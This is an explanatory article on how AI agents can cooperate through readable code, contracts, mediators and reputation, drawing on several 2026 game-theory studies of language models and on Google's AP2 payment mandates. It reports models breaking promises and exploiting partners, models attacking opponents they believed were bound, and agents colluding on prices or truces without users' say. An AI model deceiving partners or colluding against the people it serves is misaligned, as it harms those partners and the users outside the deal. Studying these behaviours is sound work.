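Readable code also makes threats more credible. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, including at random, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point, so even very unequal deals qualify.

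Suppose A's program cooperates 40% of the time if B submits a particular program that always cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. B averages 1.2 points by submitting that program and at most 1 by submitting any other, while A averages 4.2 if B submits it. If B's program also defects against any program other than the one A submitted, A can't gain by switching either, so the two programs form an equilibrium. B can see from A's code that punishment is certain, whereas the leaders in Payne's nuclear simulation had no way to show that theirs was.

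B can protect itself by committing to a program that rejects such deals. If B submits FairBot, A earns 1 point with its threatening program, because both programs defect, but would earn 3 with a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate. If A knows this in advance, it has no reason to make the threat. But if A has already committed to its program, B loses 0.2 points by refusing, so the advantage may go to whoever commits first.

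Even an equal deal can harm people outside the game. Two sellers in the earlier pricing example could each submit a program that charges the monopoly price of 5 if the other's program is identical and the competitive price of 3.33 if it isn't. If one seller switched to a program with a lower price, the other's program would immediately charge 3.33, and the seller that switched would earn at most 22.2 instead of 25. Both sellers would read each other's intentions correctly, and their customers would pay 50% more than under competition.

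## Contracts and mediators agreed between agents

An agent that reads another's source code has to understand the code and check that the other agent is running it. Agents can avoid both problems by agreeing on consequences for their actions, which apply whatever code they run. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agreements. A contract moves points between players depending on their actions, and it takes effect only if every player accepts it. A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read beforehand.

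### How a payment changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma under a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 3 points. A lone defector then keeps only 2 of its 5 points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 3 points by cooperating, whatever B does, and at most 2 by defecting. The same is true for B, so both cooperate and neither has to pay. A can choose well without knowing anything about B's rule.

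The contract also compensates players for accidental defections. If noise turns B's cooperation into a defection, A receives 3 points, the same as if B had cooperated, so A doesn't need to work out whether B meant to defect. The players therefore avoid the cycles of retaliation that trap two tit-for-tat players.

The payment must be more than 2 points, because that is how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. A smaller payment can make matters worse. Suppose it is 1.5. If B cooperates, A earns 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A should do the opposite of whatever B does, so it has to predict B's move. Without a contract, A didn't need to predict it, since defecting was always best. The new game is called Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve,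 and the worst outcome is that neither does.

A mediator solves the original dilemma differently. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best response anyway. So A never does worse by delegating.

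An agreement may help A predict what B will do, or make that prediction matter less to A's choice. The 3-point contract does both, because it gives B a clear reason to cooperate and A should cooperate whatever B does. To separate these effects, an experiment has to either improve A's information about B or change A's payoffs, but not both.

### Contracts compared with reputation

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o, and told each to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and a pricing game in which each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other.

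In some versions, the models played repeatedly with the same partners. In others, they met new partners every round and saw each partner's recent record, in some cases along with the records of that partner's past partners. For contracts, every model proposed one, the group voted, and each model then decided whether to accept the winning contract. Mediators were proposed and voted on in the same way, and each model then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

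In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models spread through the population.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | – |
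| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, but repeated play did nearly as well once the weaker models had disappeared from it. Much of the advantage of contracts therefore came from how well they worked with weak partners. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice but still picked at random to stay unpredictable.

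Reputation requires the most guesswork, because an agent has to infer a stranger's intentions from a short record. Under reputation, 58% of the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies. Under contracts and mediation, the models hardly discussed trust, which suggests they had less need to infer each other's intentions. The evidence is limited, because another model categorized the reasoning and written reasoning may not reveal what drove a choice.

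Payoffs were lower with the fuller records in all four games. The largest fall was in the investment game, from 0.67 to 0.43. This happened even though the fuller records should have made intentions clearer. If B defected last round, for example, the record of B's partner can help A tell whether B cheated a cooperator or punished a cheat.

Longer records didn't help either. When Tewolde and colleagues showed agents three past rounds of the prisoner's dilemma instead of two, cooperation fell from about 49% to 41% with the simple records and from 54% to 36% with the fuller ones. Adding a fourth round didn't lower cooperation further. The length of the record had little effect on repeated play with the same partner.

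The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. Timing may explain part of this difference, since partners have no record only in the first round, before any model has met a defector. But if agents place so little trust in a good record, a selfish agent has little reason to build one.

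The ranking was almost reversed in a stag hunt, where the main difficulty is predicting what the partner will do. Out of 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repeated play, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two kinds of record. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did no better with contracts than without them, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for them. A record seems to be enough when the partner has no motive to cheat, and a contract is most useful when the partner has one. Tewolde and colleagues did not ask the models to predict each other's moves, so their results can't show whether any arrangement helped the models understand each other.

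### When a reliable prediction doesn't help

The benchmark *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of a better prediction. It contains 1,535 scenarios based on simple two-player games. In one, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The researchers then added a few sentences to each scenario. In one version, the model read that the other party had privately stated what it intended to do. In another, the model read that the other party had signed a legal contract, with heavy penalties, committing it to the same action.

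The contract bound only the other party and left the model's own payoffs unchanged, so it differed from a statement of intention mainly in how far the model could rely on its prediction of what the other party would do. Without any addition, the six models in this test reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The contract raised this by three percentage points, the smallest gain among the five additions that Cobben and colleagues tried, so a non-binding statement of intention helped at least as much.

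The payoffs explain why. If A knows that B will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, A still earns more by defecting. The same knowledge gives A a good reason to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in Chicken, knowing that B will swerve gives A a reason to drive straight on. The crash rate in the Chicken scenarios rose from 6% to 26% when the models received a stated intention to swerve, and to 38% when they received a contract.

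These crashes could not have happened under real contracts, because both models would have swerved. Cobben and colleagues told each model that the other had to swerve, but nothing in the experiment forced either to do so. The 38% is how often both models tried to take advantage of an opponent they thought was bound. It also suggests that they found a contract more convincing than a message. Models that were better at reading intentions would do the same, but here it made the outcome worse.

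Another addition described a contract that penalised both parties for breaking it, and this also improved joint outcomes. Such a contract changes the model's own payoffs as well as its expectations, so it is closer to the 3-point contract in the prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues found that the models then played the original game's equilibrium slightly less often, but they may still have chosen well, because a large enough penalty changes the equilibrium.

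The biggest gain, 31 percentage points, came from telling each model that a respected mediator recommended the action that was best for both sides. This mediator couldn't act for anyone. Tewolde and colleagues point out that recommendations can't resolve a social dilemma between selfish players, since each player still scores higher by defecting. The result mostly shows that the models take expert advice. An agent trained hard to maximise its own score might ignore the same recommendation.

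The wording of the scenarios also affects how often models cooperate. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, 15 models reached mutual cooperation 47% of the time on average, whereas the models in CoopEval almost always defected without an agreement. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, pairs defected against each other about 91% of the time. Some of the cooperation that an agreement appears to produce may therefore depend on how the prompt describes the situation.

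### Agreements in code and in ordinary language

Real agents would have to negotiate their own terms and later agree on what those terms cover. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares terms that software can check with terms written in ordinary language. In its game, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that gets stuck earns nothing.

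Players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, and can break these promises. Wyse and colleagues told six models to care only about their own score and had each play against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In other versions, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. For a contract in code, a judge model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list, and software then made the payments. For a contract in ordinary language, the judge instead reread the whole negotiation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. A third kind, also in code, gave a player up to 20 points when the other player reached the goal.

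| Agreement | Both finish, all boards | Both finish, boards where each needs the other | Both beat their solo score, boards where only one needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 61% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 57% | 46% | 9% |
| Points for finishing, in code | 62% | – | 10% |

On boards where each player could finish alone, the players did well with every kind of contract. On boards where both players needed each other's help, contracts written in code helped, but contracts in ordinary language hurt. When only one player needed help, contracts in code raised that player's average score by 68% and had no clear effect on the stronger player's score.

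The judge's mistakes can't explain why ordinary language did so badly. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors in 1,155 moves that the judge approved as part of a contract. Each time, it confused a square in the agreement with one nearby. (This count leaves out any moves that the judge wrongly refused to cover.)

The players relied too much on their agreements. On boards where each needed two chips from the other, contracts of either kind covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to arrange further help. They proposed 3.0 further exchanges per game and accepted 1.4 when the contract was in code, but proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7 when it was in ordinary language. When they declined an exchange, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time under ordinary language and 74% under code.

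A short list may just make it easier to notice what is missing. Researchers could test this by giving both players an approved list but leaving enforcement to the judge. The results for ordinary-language contracts are also less stable than the others. Most models played each board only once, and when GPT-4.1 played each board five times, its finishing rate with these contracts changed by ten percentage points.

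### Partners that break their promises

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other. These games are the clearest test of whether a contract makes a partner's intention matter less, because the same two models played with and without a contract. The table gives each player's average score, with the first mover's first.

| First mover and partner | No contract | Contract in code |
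|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen moved first without a contract, it let GPT-4.1 supply the chips for its steps and then stopped cooperating. It kept only 6 of its 102 promises. With a contract, software took the chips Qwen owed, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.2 to 48.5 without GPT-4.1 needing to understand Qwen any better.

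Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, so a contract had little to fix. The pair's combined score fell by 10 to 14 points when they used one. GPT-4.1 lost the most, perhaps because it could no longer break its promises, which it had done 28 times without a contract.

In another game, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed on a contract despite sharing a mistaken belief. Neither could cross the board alone, but the blue player wrongly claimed that it could, and the red player agreed. The blue player also noticed that the first offer covered the wrong squares, and after two more rounds they had a list that gave each of them the chips it lacked. The mistake still affected the terms, because the red player had added a green chip to persuade a partner that it thought didn't need a deal.

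### Gaps and unfair terms

A contract reduces agents' need to read each other while they carry it out, but reading each other matters more while they negotiate it. Wyse and colleagues varied how much GPT-4.1 agents knew about each other's position on boards where only one player needed help. When each could see the other's position, the stronger player used this information to negotiate contracts that promised it 12.9 more points than it had to give, compared with 5.1 more when they couldn't.

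Contracts that shared out points were often one-sided. On these boards, only one player would receive anything in 39% of cases, and for the Qwen models in 74%. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded 20 points for its help, the weaker offered 5, and they settled on 18. The weaker player still had good reason to accept, because finishing is worth about 70 points before the payment and getting stuck is worth nothing. Contracts about squares were more even, with both players covering the same number in 49% of cases. On boards where the players had equal positions, the player that opened the negotiation still secured about 60% of the points.

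A generous agent can agree to a contract that makes it lose more than it gains. In CoopEval's public goods game, each player earns 1 point if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points and Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

A badly designed contract may not change anyone's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the investment game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. The vote helped, because a group needs only one good proposal. But agents can still reject a good contract and defect, and if each expects the others to do so, none gains by accepting alone.

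An agreement between agents may also harm people outside it. The two sellers in the earlier pricing example could keep their prices at the monopoly level by signing a contract that makes either one pay the other more than the 3.1 it gains by undercutting. Anthropic's coding agents could likewise have signed a contract to accept the winner of their tournament. The contract would have made their truce more reliable, but the users would still have had no say in it.

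### Who enforces the agreement

In these games, the software can carry out every payment. Outside a game, someone has to observe what the agents did and be able to collect the payment. If an enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma catches only half of all defections, the payment has to be more than 4 points, rather than more than 2, to deter defection. The threat of a payment also deters only agents that can pay. Wyse and colleagues dealt with this by giving a score of zero to any player that couldn't supply a chip it owed under a contract.

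The enforcer also needs to be trustworthy. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that legal contracts are costly to enforce and can't cover every situation, and that mediators may pursue their own interests. In Wyse and colleagues' experiment, the judge was Qwen-3-235B, which was also one of the players. Its error rate was low, which is encouraging, but might rise if an agent worded its terms to mislead the judge.

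Secure hardware can replace some of this trust. Schlegel and Sun describe processors that run a program in a sealed area and let outsiders verify which program it is. If a mediator ran there, players could check that it follows its published plan. However, researchers have extracted information from such processors by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The hardware also can't verify that an agent delivered the goods it promised.

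Payment systems for AI agents already use a limited kind of machine-readable commitment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to let sellers and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. In the version announced then, an "intent mandate" records the user's instructions for a purchase the agent may make later, such as the type of product and a price limit. A "cart mandate" records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price. Cryptographic signatures make any change to the terms detectable.

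Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for running shoes costing up to $150. If the agent tries to spend $180, the signed limit gives the seller or payment company grounds to refuse. But the mandate only permits a purchase and doesn't commit the agent to any choice within the limit, so the agent may still buy nothing, choose another seller, or pay $150 for shoes it could have bought for $100. If the seller's agent can read the mandate, it learns the most that the buyer can pay, which could raise the price. A cart mandate shows that the user has approved an exact price, but the user gives that approval after the negotiation is over.
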